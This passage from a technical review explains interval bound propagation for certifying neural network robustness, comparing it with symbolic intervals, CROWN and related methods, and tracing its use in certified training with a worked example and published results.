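An input and an output are connected by n paths with random signs. As in a random walk, most of them cancel, so the size of their sum typically grows as √n. IBP instead adds their absolute values, and that sum grows as n. At a width of 500, the IBP radius is on average about 18 times the optimal one. This ratio doesn't depend on the variance of the weights, so starting with smaller weights makes the boxes narrower but no closer to optimal in relative terms.

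Tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues group the layers in pairs and show that each pair reduces tightness at least as much as a two-layer network does. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has width n, tau is at most tau(n)^⌊L/2⌋. For six layers with a hidden width of 500, tau is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP radius is on average more than 5,000 times the optimal one.

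ReLUs tighten the bounds only a little. With random weights, each ReLU is off with probability one half, which leaves about half as many paths and raises the tightness of a wide two-layer network by a factor of √2. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with the theoretical 1.414.

Interval bounds can be just as loose for a network that does something useful. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a much larger space, and a linear network compresses each point to k numbers and then reconstructs it perfectly. If the subspace has a random orientation, the IBP radius of a reconstructed coordinate is on average about 2k/π times epsilon, while the optimal radius is about √(2k/π) times epsilon. For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. Training can change tightness a great deal, and interval training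 can bring it close to 1.

### Splitting the input

IBP is exact on a single point, so its excess shrinks as the input box shrinks. This suggests cutting the box into pieces, propagating each piece separately and keeping the worst result. In the worked example, we can leave x₁ in [−1, 1] and cut the range of x₂ into four slices. For the slice [0.5, 1], a₁ is at most 2 and a₂ at most 0.5, so m is at least 0.5. The other three slices give the same bound, which certifies the label. With N slices the bound is 1 − 2/N, which approaches the true minimum of 1.

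The choice of which input to slice matters. Slicing x₁ doesn't tighten the bound here, however thin the slices are. In the slice that ends at x₁ = 1, a₁ and a₂ can both still reach 2, so the bound stays at −1.

Wang and colleagues prove that splitting the input box tightens the bounds in general. If a box of width w is cut into N slices along each input, the output bounds are at most 2Cw/N wider than the true output range, where C limits how many times wider than its input box an IBP output can be. For a ReLU network, C can be the largest row sum of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|, so the same growth that loosens the bounds also increases the number of slices needed.

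The drawback of splitting is that cutting each of d inputs into N slices makes N^d boxes. Ten slices for each of five inputs make 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image makes about 10²³⁶. Practical verifiers cut only the boxes that remain undecided, but the number of boxes still grows rapidly with the number of inputs. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), the successor to *Formal Security Analysis*, reports that bisecting inputs becomes drastically less efficient as their number grows.

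Precise results take a lot of computation even when only one input varies. Wang and colleagues examined a collision-avoidance network in which only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000. To separate safe distances from unsafe ones, their verifier checked about 262,000 pieces of this range. It found no violation up to a distance of about 6,402 and located the unsafe cases beyond it.

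### Merging layers and symbolic intervals

Another remedy is to delay taking bounds until terms with opposite signs have cancelled. Elision of the last layer does this by merging two affine layers into one, which works for any two affine layers with nothing between them. In the linear version of the worked example, merging reduces the radius from 4 to the optimal 2. But the merged matrix can be much larger than the original two. A layer from 500 neurons to 10 and another from 10 back to 500 have 10,000 weights in total, while the merged layer has 250,000.

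Most networks have an activation between affine layers, so those layers can be merged only if every ReLU between them is stable on the current box. In the worked example, let x₁ lie in [2, 4] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both ReLUs are then on, so m = 3 − 2x₁, which has range [−5, −1]. This proves that the rival class wins everywhere in the box, whereas plain IBP gives [−7, 1], which contains zero and so doesn't determine the winner. But the merged formula is valid only for this box, so a verifier has to derive a new one for each input.

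Symbolic intervals automate this process. ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built, stores two formulas for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound, both linear in the network's inputs. It handles the layers as follows:

- At an affine layer, it applies the usual interval rule to formulas instead of numbers, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.
- At a ReLU that is on throughout the box, it keeps the formulas. At one that is off throughout, it replaces them with 0.
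- At an unstable ReLU between zero and an upper bound u, it generally gives up the formulas and continues with the plain interval [0, u].

In the steering example, the formulas 2x + 3y and x + y pass through their ReLUs unchanged. ReluVal subtracts the second from the first to get x + 2y and only then substitutes the input ranges, which gives the exact interval [6, 16]. Cutting the range of y in half and using plain intervals on each half gives [2, 20] overall, which is also enough to prove that the angle never exceeds 20.

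These formulas take more memory than plain intervals. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes them as two matrices per layer, each with a row for every neuron, a column for every network input, and a column for the constants. For a layer of 512 neurons in an MNIST network, the matrices hold 803,840 numbers, compared with 1,024 for plain intervals.

Unstable ReLUs are a more serious limitation. In the worked example with inputs in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal discards both formulas and returns −1, the same bound as IBP. CROWN avoids this by keeping a linear formula even at an unstable ReLU.

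ReluVal instead combines symbolic intervals with splitting, since smaller boxes leave fewer ReLUs unstable. To choose which input to bisect, it scores each input by multiplying the steepest slope the output could have in that input by the width of the input's range. In the worked example, this rule of thumb gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 2, so it selects x₁, even though splitting x₁ does not tighten the plain interval bounds.

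A verifier can also check whether an output only rises or only falls as an input increases. If so, the output's extremes occur at the two ends of that input's range, and the verifier can ignore everything between them. In the example, the slope of m in x₁ lies between −2 and 0, so the verifier only needs to try x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. At x₁ = 1, the hidden neurons compute 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, which are never negative, so ReluVal's formulas give m = 3 − (1 + x₂) − (1 − x₂) = 1. At x₁ = −1, both neurons output 0 and m is 3. Two symbolic passes therefore find the true minimum of 1, which plain slicing of x₂ only approaches.

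Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Compared with plain intervals and splitting, symbolic intervals roughly halved the average number of successive bisections and reduced the running time by 99.99%. The running time fell so much because each additional level of bisection can double the number of boxes. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than the complete verifier Reluplex, though the gain varied widely. ReluVal took about four hours to settle one property that Reluplex had not settled in five days, but both took more than 32 hours on another.

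On an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe at the smallest perturbation radius tested and 721 at twice that radius. At larger radii, the share of images it proved safe fell quickly and more runs timed out.

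## What do intervals cost, and what do tighter methods gain?

In the worked example with epsilon = 1, plain and symbolic intervals both give a lower bound of −1 on the margin, while the true minimum is 1. CROWN gets a tighter bound by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. Its bounds are usually tighter than IBP's, but they take far more time and memory to compute.

### Linear bounds on the worked example

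Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. On this interval, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The ReLU also never falls below the line sz, for any slope s between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the formula for the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU has a positive weight and the upper line where the weight is negative.

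In the worked example, z₁ and z₂ lie in [−2, 2], so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both ReLUs have weight −1 in m, so only upper lines matter:

a₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and a₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1,

m = 3 − a₁ − a₂ ≥ 1 − (z₁ + z₂)/2,

(z₁ + z₂)/2 = x₁ ≤ 1, so m ≥ 0.

The input x₂ cancels, which removes the conflict behind IBP's bound of −1. The remaining error comes from the lines: at the input (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1, but the upper line allows each to reach 1.5. For a general epsilon, the same steps give a lower bound of 3 − 3 epsilon.

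| Method | Lower bound on m at epsilon = 1 | Certifies every epsilon below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | 0 | 1 |
| Exact | 1 | 1.5 |

### Counting operations and memory

In a network with n inputs and L layers of n neurons each, IBP multiplies each layer's weight matrix W by the centre of the current box, and |W| by its radius. Each product takes n² multiplications, so the total is 2n²L, about as many as two ordinary forward passes. Besides the weights, IBP stores only the current box, which is 2n numbers.

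CROWN needs bounds on the input of every ReLU before it can choose the lines. To get them for layer k, it writes all n neurons of that layer as linear functions of the layer before, then substitutes backwards until it reaches the inputs. Each substitution multiplies one n-by-n matrix by another, which takes n³ multiplications, and CROWN does this separately for the lower and upper bounds. Layer k needs k − 1 substitutions, so the total for L layers is n³L(L − 1). For six layers of 500 neurons, IBP needs 3 million multiplications and CROWN needs 3.75 billion, or 1,250 times as many.

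Memory is often the tighter limit. A convolution layer with 32 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 32,768 neurons. IBP stores 65,536 numbers for it, but a full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has about 1.07 billion entries, which take 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Most of these entries are zero when the layers are close together, because each neuron sees only a small window of the layer before. But the windows widen with every substitution. Two convolutions of width 3, for example, combine into a window of width 5. The coefficients also stop repeating across the image, since each ReLU has its own bounding lines. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN used more than 12 gigabytes to verify a single image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, on a small four-layer convolutional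 network.

Some compromises between IBP and CROWN need less computation than CROWN. CROWN-IBP takes the hidden layers' bounds from IBP and makes only one backward pass, starting from the margins. With ten classes, this pass starts from nine rows of coefficients instead of 500, so it adds only about 11 million multiplications in the six-layer example. The hidden bounds are looser than CROWN's, which makes the lines looser too. In the worked example, CROWN-IBP loses no tightness, because IBP's bounds on z₁ and z₂ are already exact. Lyu and colleagues propose linear bound propagation (LBP), which carries formulas in the inputs forwards, as symbolic intervals do, but keeps them at unstable ReLUs. On an ordinary MNIST classifier, IBP took 0.006 seconds per image, CROWN-IBP 0.011, LBP 0.027 and CROWN 0.25.

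### Measured times

The best-known timings are from 2018, when Gowal and colleagues measured how long a small MNIST network took to train for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on a single graphics processor. Standard training took 1.5 seconds, IBP training 3.5 seconds, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps 8.5 seconds. A method by Wong and colleagues, which trains on bounds from a linear relaxation, took 2 minutes, even with random projections to speed it up.

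*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) compares the running times of three methods in the same software library and shows how they grow with network depth. One of them, α-CROWN, repeatedly adjusts the slopes of CROWN's lower lines to improve the final bound.

| Method | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.21 ms | 2.35 ms |
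| CROWN | 13.7 ms | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1,070 ms | 4,330 ms |

Doubling the depth roughly doubles the time for IBP and quadruples it for the other two, as expected from the operation counts. CROWN is only 11 to 23 times slower than IBP here. The networks are small, and a large matrix product uses parallel hardware more efficiently than many small steps do.

Linear bounds may not finish on large networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran several tools on 44 networks, with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The library auto_LiRPA finished IBP on all 44 networks and DeepPoly, a linear-bound method closely related to CROWN, on 41. No existing tool in the comparison completed DeepPoly on the two largest networks, which have 2.9 million and 13.6 million neurons.

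The team's own tool, Scepter, completed both. Which coefficients can be nonzero depends only on the network's architecture, so Scepter computes this once and generates specialised code that it can reuse for every input. The extra speed also helps a verifier prove more properties when it splits the input box. In a test on 80 stability properties of a neural quadrotor controller, splitting with Scepter's DeepPoly proved all 80 within 19 seconds each, while splitting with auto_LiRPA's DeepPoly proved only 12 within 25 seconds each.

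Spreading the work over several processors is another way around the memory limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a scheme that roughly halves peak memory with two processors, but it replaces some of the intermediate linear bounds with IBP, so the results are looser. A second scheme leaves the bounds unchanged and saves 34–39% of peak memory on wide fully connected networks.

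### The gain depends on how the network was trained

The AI2 experiments found that intervals are close to useless for a network trained only for accuracy. Lyu and colleagues report that more than 95% of the neurons in one such network were unstable. Linear bounds help most at unstable ReLUs, and on this network they were several orders of magnitude tighter than intervals.

Training with IBP changes the results. Gowal and colleagues calculated the verified error of IBP-trained networks twice, once with IBP alone and once with their exact solver and its fallback.

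| Dataset | Epsilon | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, a solver given up to ten minutes per image certified only 16 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP did with two forward passes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the solver certified 590 more. The rule that IBP-trained networks are easy for IBP to certify therefore holds well at large radii but poorly at small ones, probably because training at a small radius puts less pressure on the network to keep its intervals tight.

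Tighter methods gain little on many IBP-trained networks. Lyu and colleagues explain that most ReLUs in these networks are inactive throughout the input box. An inactive ReLU outputs exactly zero, so its linear bounds and its interval are the same. Their experiments with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, fit this explanation. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network of this type, linear bounds reduced the verified error at 2/255 from 52.02% to 47.26%. At 8/255, they reduced it only from 69.05% to 68.45% on the corresponding network.

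### When linear bounds are guaranteed to be at least as tight

Surprisingly, CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP. Lyu and colleagues explain this by showing that IBP is a special case of CROWN in which the two lines bounding each ReLU are horizontal, at heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). CROWN's final bounds are at least as tight as IBP's if each of its lines is at least as close to the ReLU, everywhere between l and u, as the horizontal line it replaces.

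The usual upper line always meets this condition. At an unstable ReLU, the lower line meets it only if its slope is 0, because a line with a positive slope drops below zero when z is negative. Lyu and colleagues call this the tight strategy and prove that, under it, CROWN, CROWN-IBP and LBP are never looser than IBP.

CROWN's usual choice, the adaptive strategy, has no such guarantee. It sets the lower line's slope to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 if u is smaller, which minimizes the area between the two lines. This can give a looser bound than IBP, for example if the hidden layer of the worked example stays the same but the margin is 1 + a₁ + a₂, with x₁ in [−0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both z₁ and z₂ then lie in [−1.9, 2.1], so the adaptive strategy uses the lower line z for both ReLUs. The resulting bound is 1 + z₁ + z₂ = 1 + 2x₁, which can be as low as −0.8. IBP gives 1, the exact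 minimum, because a ReLU is never negative.

The choice of bounding lines can have a large effect on real networks. Lyu and colleagues tested an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 classifier at a perturbation size of 8/255 and found a verified error of 70.10% with IBP. With adaptive lines, CROWN-IBP gave 85.66% and LBP certified no images. With tight lines, CROWN-IBP gave 70.01% and LBP gave 70.05%. Full CROWN did not fit in 12 GB of GPU memory, and on a CPU it took about half an hour per image.

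On the ordinary MNIST classifier, the adaptive strategy usually gave the tighter bounds. Since both strategies are sound, a verifier can run both and keep the better bound, though this doubles the computation. α-CROWN is more thorough because it adjusts the slopes.

Intervals also do well on the networks that Fingerhut and colleagues timed. Each network subtracts the output of one subnetwork from that of another, and neither subnetwork has negative weights. IBP is exact on each subnetwork and loses precision only in the final subtraction. For eight-layer networks, IBP's output intervals were on average 5% wider than the range the team found by sampling, compared with 26% for CROWN and 0.2% for α-CROWN.

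### Uses where cost decides

Interval propagation works on any calculation made of suitable steps, not just trained networks. Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied it to electricity grids. A grid operator chooses how much each generator produces and how much flexible demand to serve, aiming for the largest economic surplus. There are penalties for line overloads, including those that would occur if any one of a long list of lines failed. The team wrote the surplus as a sequence of affine maps, absolute values and ReLUs, then used IBP to bound it over all permitted choices.

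On grids of up to 617 buses (connection points), the team could compare this bound with the true optimum from Gurobi, a commercial solver. The average gap was below 3.98% at every grid size, and the largest single gap was 22.56%. At 617 buses, IBP was on average about 15,000 times faster than Gurobi, and at most 32,190 times faster. Gurobi also finds the best choice, whereas IBP only bounds how good that choice can be. But Gurobi hit memory limits on larger grids, while IBP handled 8,316 buses with 6,289 possible line failures in 23.8 seconds on average.

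Even a loose bound can make it unnecessary to run the solver. If the upper bound on the surplus is negative, no permitted choice can avoid a loss. The bound was negative for at least one time period in 89 of the 275 test cases.

Engineers also use neural networks as fast substitutes, called surrogates, for slow physical simulations. If they know a material's stiffness only to within a range, they want the resulting range of stresses. The standard method uses an optimizer to search for the smallest and largest outputs, which requires running the surrogate many times. In *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026) timed this method against CROWN and IBP on a simple one-dimensional test function. The optimizer took about 217 seconds, CROWN 0.023 seconds and IBP 0.001 seconds.

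Training took longer with CROWN than with IBP, but CROWN's intervals covered more of the true ranges. For a one-dimensional differential equation with 500 training examples, training took 84 seconds with IBP and 1,001 with CROWN. CROWN's intervals covered 90% of the true ranges on average and were 8% wider than the true ranges. IBP's intervals covered 69%, despite being twice as wide as the true ranges. The methods were much closer in a two-dimensional problem, where the intervals passed through one hidden layer instead of four. IBP's intervals covered 93% after 563 seconds of training, and CROWN's covered 94% after 652 seconds.

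None of these coverage figures is 100%, although both methods are sound. The bounds contain everything the surrogate can output, but the surrogate only approximates the physical system.

### Why intervals remain the reference point

IBP is CROWN with horizontal lines, so comparing the two on the same network shows exactly what the sloping lines add. Tighter methods also use intervals. LeCates and Wu's Luna tool, for example, begins CROWN with an IBP pass, then runs backward passes to tighten the bounds at layers that still have unstable neurons.

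Certified training must recompute bounds at every step because the weights keep changing. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the method of choice here, partly because its loss is easier to optimize. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, IBP is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Verifiers that run after training and split the problem into cases have instead converged on linear bounds.

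## How did interval bounds become a training method?

The first certified training methods used tighter bounds than intervals. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed all the activations that a perturbed input can produce in a convex set, then trained the network to reduce the worst loss anywhere in that set. Finding this worst case means solving a linear program, which would take too long to do for every training image. But every linear program has a dual problem, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a valid bound. The method can therefore use a dual solution that is quick to compute instead of the best one.

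These methods were still slow. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) reports that the first attempts at provably robust training scaled to networks with at most two convolutional layers.

### DiffAI: gradients through a bound

The AI2 verifier could handle much larger networks, but it analysed them only after training. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) moved the same calculation into the training loop. Its system, DiffAI, calculates a worst-case loss from the shape that comes out of the last layer, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

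Training a network on box bounds requires almost no new technique. The affine rule uses W and |W|, and the ReLU rule applies a ReLU to both ends of an interval. These operations have a well-defined slope except at isolated kinks, which ordinary network training already handles. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a loss depends on each weight, can therefore treat the bounds as a few extra layers.

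The worked example shows what such a gradient can do. Give x₂ an adjustable weight w between 0 and 1, so that

z₁ = x₁ + w·x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − w·x₂,

with m = 3 − a₁ − a₂ as before. The original network has w = 1. With epsilon at 1, both hidden intervals are [−(1 + w), 1 + w], so IBP's lower bound on the margin is 3 − 2(1 + w) = 1 − 2w. Its slope in w is −2, so reducing w by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2. At w = 0 the bound reaches 1.

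The true minimum of the margin is 1 for every w between 0 and 1. Training on the bound can therefore remove the false alarm without making the network more robust, by moving the weights to values where the interval bounds are exact. The drawback in this case is that the network ends up ignoring x₂.

DiffAI offered several shapes, including boxes and zonotopes, that trade speed against precision. A common zonotope rule encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. In the original worked example, these are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so a₁ + a₂ lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2, and the margin lies in [0, 4]. Boxes give [−1, 3], and the true range is [1, 3]. The zonotope has the better lower bound, which matters for certification, but it requires more computation. An MNIST image starts with 784 line segments, one per pixel, and each affine layer must transform all of them as well as the centre, while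 a box needs only its centre and radius.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits DiffAI with showing that boxes scale to much larger networks than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. It lists DiffAI's verified error as 3.4% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 47.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. These figures are hard to compare with later ones because DiffAI normalized its images differently and so used different radii.

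### From worst-case scores to a loss

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues argued that a network can adapt to loose bounds during training, so tighter relaxations are unnecessary, although the evidence at the time still seemed to favour them. They kept DiffAI's boxes but changed the loss, merged the last layer into the margin (the elision step described earlier) and introduced the perturbation gradually.

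Their loss starts from a pessimistic set of scores. The correct class gets the lower end of its interval, and every rival gets the upper end of its own. Feeding these into cross-entropy gives

interval loss = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−lower bound on marginⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the rival classes. With elision, each margin's bound comes from the combined formula instead of from two separate score intervals.

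The interval loss is never smaller than the true worst loss in the box, because cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls. It is often larger, partly because the margin bounds can be loose and partly because the formula combines the smallest margin for each incorrect class, even though those margins may occur at different inputs.

The full training loss mixes this with the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image:

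L = kappa · ordinary loss + (1 − kappa) · interval loss.

Training is standard at kappa = 1 and uses only the interval loss at kappa = 0. Gowal and colleagues lowered kappa from 1 to a final value of 0.5 or 0 while raising epsilon from zero to its target. Without the gradual increase in epsilon, none of their MNIST networks at radius 0.4 learned anything useful.

The worked example has two classes, so its interval loss is easy to calculate. With epsilon at 1 and w at 1:

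- At the original input, m = 3, so the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.05.
- IBP's lower bound on m is −1, so the interval loss is ln(1 + e¹) ≈ 1.31.
- With kappa at 0.5, the training loss is (0.05 + 1.31)/2 ≈ 0.68.

The true worst case is m = 1, with a loss of 0.31. Without elision, the margin bound would be −3 and the interval loss would be 3.05.

At w = 1, the interval loss falls by about 0.73 per unit increase in the margin bound, and the bound falls by 2 per unit increase in w, so the loss rises by about 1.46 per unit increase in w. One gradient descent training step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w from 1 to about 0.85. This raises the margin bound from −1 to −0.71 and reduces the interval loss from 1.31 to 1.11.

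If the interval loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the exponentials in the sum add up to less than 1, so every margin has a positive lower bound and the label is certified. With two classes, a certified label also implies a loss below ln 2.

Gowal and colleagues compared cross-entropy with a softplus loss, which penalizes each rival class j separately by ln(1 + exp(−lower bound on marginⱼ)). The two losses are identical when there are only two classes, so any difference comes from having several rivals. On their smallest MNIST network at radius 0.4, switching to cross-entropy reduced the verified error by 4.42 percentage points, slightly more than elision did.

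They also tracked how the bounds changed during training on a toy problem with 13 random points in the plane. The network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Before training, the interval box around its outputs was far larger than the set of sampled outputs. After 800 steps, the box fitted that set much more closely.

### The results of 2018

*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), the conference version of this work, compares verified errors with earlier published results. The table gives the best earlier figure the paper lists at each radius. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

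| Dataset | Epsilon | Earlier best | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 10.21% | 4.48% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 37.56% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

Training with interval bounds, which take less compute than any other available bound, more than halved the best previous verified error on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3. The IBP network also misclassified only 1.66% of unperturbed digits, compared with 13.52% for a network that the team trained with the linear-relaxation method of Wong and colleagues.

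Part of IBP's advantage came from network size. IBP takes so little computation that Gowal and colleagues could train a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, whereas they could not scale the linear-relaxation method beyond 47,000. They report that IBP also did better at equal network sizes, except on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255.

That exception is IBP's one clear loss in the table. The best published network of Wong and colleagues had a verified error of 46.11%, almost four points lower than IBP's. When Gowal and colleagues retrained the rival method, it reached 49.96%, which IBP roughly matched only because it used a larger network. In their experience, linear relaxations work better when the perturbation radius is small. The SVHN result is effectively a tie.

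The table's figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 makes the gain from IBP alone look much larger than it was. Zhang and colleagues, whose co-authors include Gowal, report in a footnote that reaching it required an additional adversarial training loss using PGD. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91% with an exact solver and 73.52% with IBP alone. Both still beat 78.22%, but an earlier method had already reached 73.33% at the slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255. Training was also very long, with 3,200 passes through the data on 32 of Google's tensor processors.

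On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassified 50.51% of unperturbed images, compared with 16.66% for standard training. Its error under PGD attack was 65.23%, better than the 75.95% for the team's own adversarially trained network. But under a weaker attack its error was 60.1%, compared with 52.96% for the best published adversarially trained network. Provable robustness therefore still meant considerably lower natural accuracy and resistance to known attacks.

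Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, using photographs in 1,000 classes reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, its verified error was 93.87%, while a network that always gives the same answer would score 99.9%. The trained network was therefore provably right on only about 6% of images. Its natural error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% after standard training.

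Meanwhile, Mirman, Singh and Vechev of the DiffAI team trained provably robust versions of deeper architectures, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which have dozens of layers and many shortcuts between them. Their system lets the user insert layers that adjust the precision of the abstraction partway through the network, and includes a small language for combining ordinary and worst-case losses. Zhang and colleagues list the system's verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 76.8%.

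### CROWN-IBP: a tighter bound to start with

A network begins training with random weights, for which intervals are extremely loose. Zhang and colleagues found that training on IBP alone frequently diverged at this stage. Linear bounds would give a better signal, but full CROWN takes too much computation. Their solution was CROWN-IBP, the compromise described earlier. Its forward interval pass gives a first lower bound on each margin, m_IBP, and its single backward pass gives a second, m_CROWN-IBP. The interval loss then uses a weighted average of the two:

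(1 − beta) · m_IBP + beta · m_CROWN-IBP.

The combined number is a valid lower bound, because an average of two numbers that are at most the true minimum is also at most the true minimum. The rest of the loss, including kappa, is unchanged.

In the worked example, m_IBP is −1 and m_CROWN-IBP is 0. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at beta = 1, 0.97 at beta = 0.5, and 1.31 at beta = 0, which is the IBP loss. Zhang and colleagues normally lowered beta from 1 to 0 while epsilon grew, so training started with the tighter bound and finished with pure IBP. They suspected that linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the radius where linear relaxations had outperformed IBP, they kept beta at 1 throughout.

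CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row of coefficients per class, so for K classes it takes roughly K times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. It also suits convolutional networks, because it only applies each convolution in reverse to a small set of rows, which standard software does well. Full CROWN must multiply convolutions together, and graphics processors had no efficient operation for that. On a small MNIST network, the linear-relaxation method of Wong and colleagues was 8 times slower than CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory, even with random projections.

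Zhang and colleagues retrained IBP on the same architecture for a direct comparison. They tried three schedules for kappa with each method, and the table gives the lowest verified error from each set of three.

| Dataset | Epsilon | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.75% | 2.24% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 4.75% | 4.13% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.47% | 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 14.80% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% |
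| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% |

The largest gain is at 2/255, where IBP had been weakest. CROWN-IBP's verified error of 46.03% is about the same as the 46.11% of Wong and colleagues, and its natural error is lower, at 28.48% against 31.72%. However, this network was trained with beta at 1, so certifying it also requires the backward pass. In the other CIFAR-10 rows beta ended at 0, so the final stage of training used the same loss as IBP. The improvement there must come from the effect of the tighter bounds on the weights earlier in training.

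CROWN-IBP also improved the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a range of networks with each method by varying kappa on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Among networks with a verified error of about 70%, the natural error was roughly 55% with IBP and 45% with CROWN-IBP.

### Loss fusion: removing the number of classes

One row per class is practical for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this dependence on the number of classes with a technique called loss fusion. Training needs only one number per example, the loss, so they bound the loss directly instead of bounding every margin first.

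The loss is ln S, where

S = 1 + Σⱼ exp(−marginⱼ).

An upper bound on S therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. IBP first gives an interval for each margin. The exponential curve bends upwards, so over that interval it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Replacing each exponential with its line gives an upper bound on S that is linear in the margins. The backward pass then carries only one row to the input, however many classes there are, and its running time grows no faster than that of an ordinary pass.

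In the worked example, IBP places m in [−1, 3]. At these ends exp(−m) is about 2.718 and 0.050, and the line between them gives

S ≤ 1 + 0.050 + 0.667 · (3 − m).

The backward pass shows that m is at least 0, so S is at most about 3.05 and the loss at most about 1.12.

| Bound on the worst loss | Value |
|---|---|
| IBP | 1.31 |
| Loss fusion | 1.12 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.69 |
| Exact | 0.31 |

Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the loss computed from the margin intervals used to draw the lines. Here those intervals come from IBP, so the fused bound is never looser than IBP's. Fusion scales better than CROWN-IBP, but its bound can be looser, as the example shows, because the line lies well above the exponential in the middle of a wide interval.

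Loss fusion cut the time for one pass through the training data from 56 seconds to 33 on a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, compared with 22 for IBP and 12 for standard training. It also halved the memory, from 20.5 to 10.3 gigabytes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the unfused method ran out of memory on all four architectures tested. Fused training fitted in memory on all four and took between 2.9 and 4.8 times as long as standard training.

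The fused method had a lower verified error than IBP on all four architectures, by 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. Its best CIFAR-10 network had a verified error of 66.62%, only slightly better than CROWN-IBP's 66.94%. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, its verified error was 91.27%, compared with 93.87% for Gowal and colleagues, who used intervals alone. Natural error hardly changed, at 83.77%.

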